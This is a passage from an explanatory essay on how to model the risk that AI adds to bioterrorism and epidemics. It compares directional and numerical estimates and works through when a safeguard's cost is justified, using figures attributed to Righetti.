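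Risk models can also use words instead of numbers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) also multiply attempt rate, success rate and severity, but they judge only which way each is moving. They consider it likely that AI-assisted planning will increase both attempts and successes, but stress that this judgment does not indicate how large the increase will be. This approach avoids false precision, but readers can't tell a 5% rise from a sevenfold one, and a safeguard justified by a sevenfold rise may be wasteful if the rise is only 5%.

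The main reply to the critics is that decisions about these risks already imply an estimate. When a company decides whether to block biology questions, it acts as though the risk is above or below some level, even if it never states that level. *Dark Speculation* argues that companies, regulators or both will inevitably have to quantify these risks, and notes that American law already requires insurers to estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened.

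That level is often easier to work out than the risk itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $1 billion a year in lost research and removes a tenth of the risk that AI adds. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, in line with American government practice, and assumes 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. The safeguard pays for itself if AI adds more than about 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti's central estimate of the increase is about twenty times that, and the reviewers' about ten times, so the safeguard would be worth its cost even if both estimates were far too high.

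An equally effective safeguard costing $50 billion a year would break even at about 2.3 percentage points. That is more than twice Righetti's central estimate but well within the range of uncertainty, so the decision would depend on the inputs with the weakest evidence, especially how many people would try.
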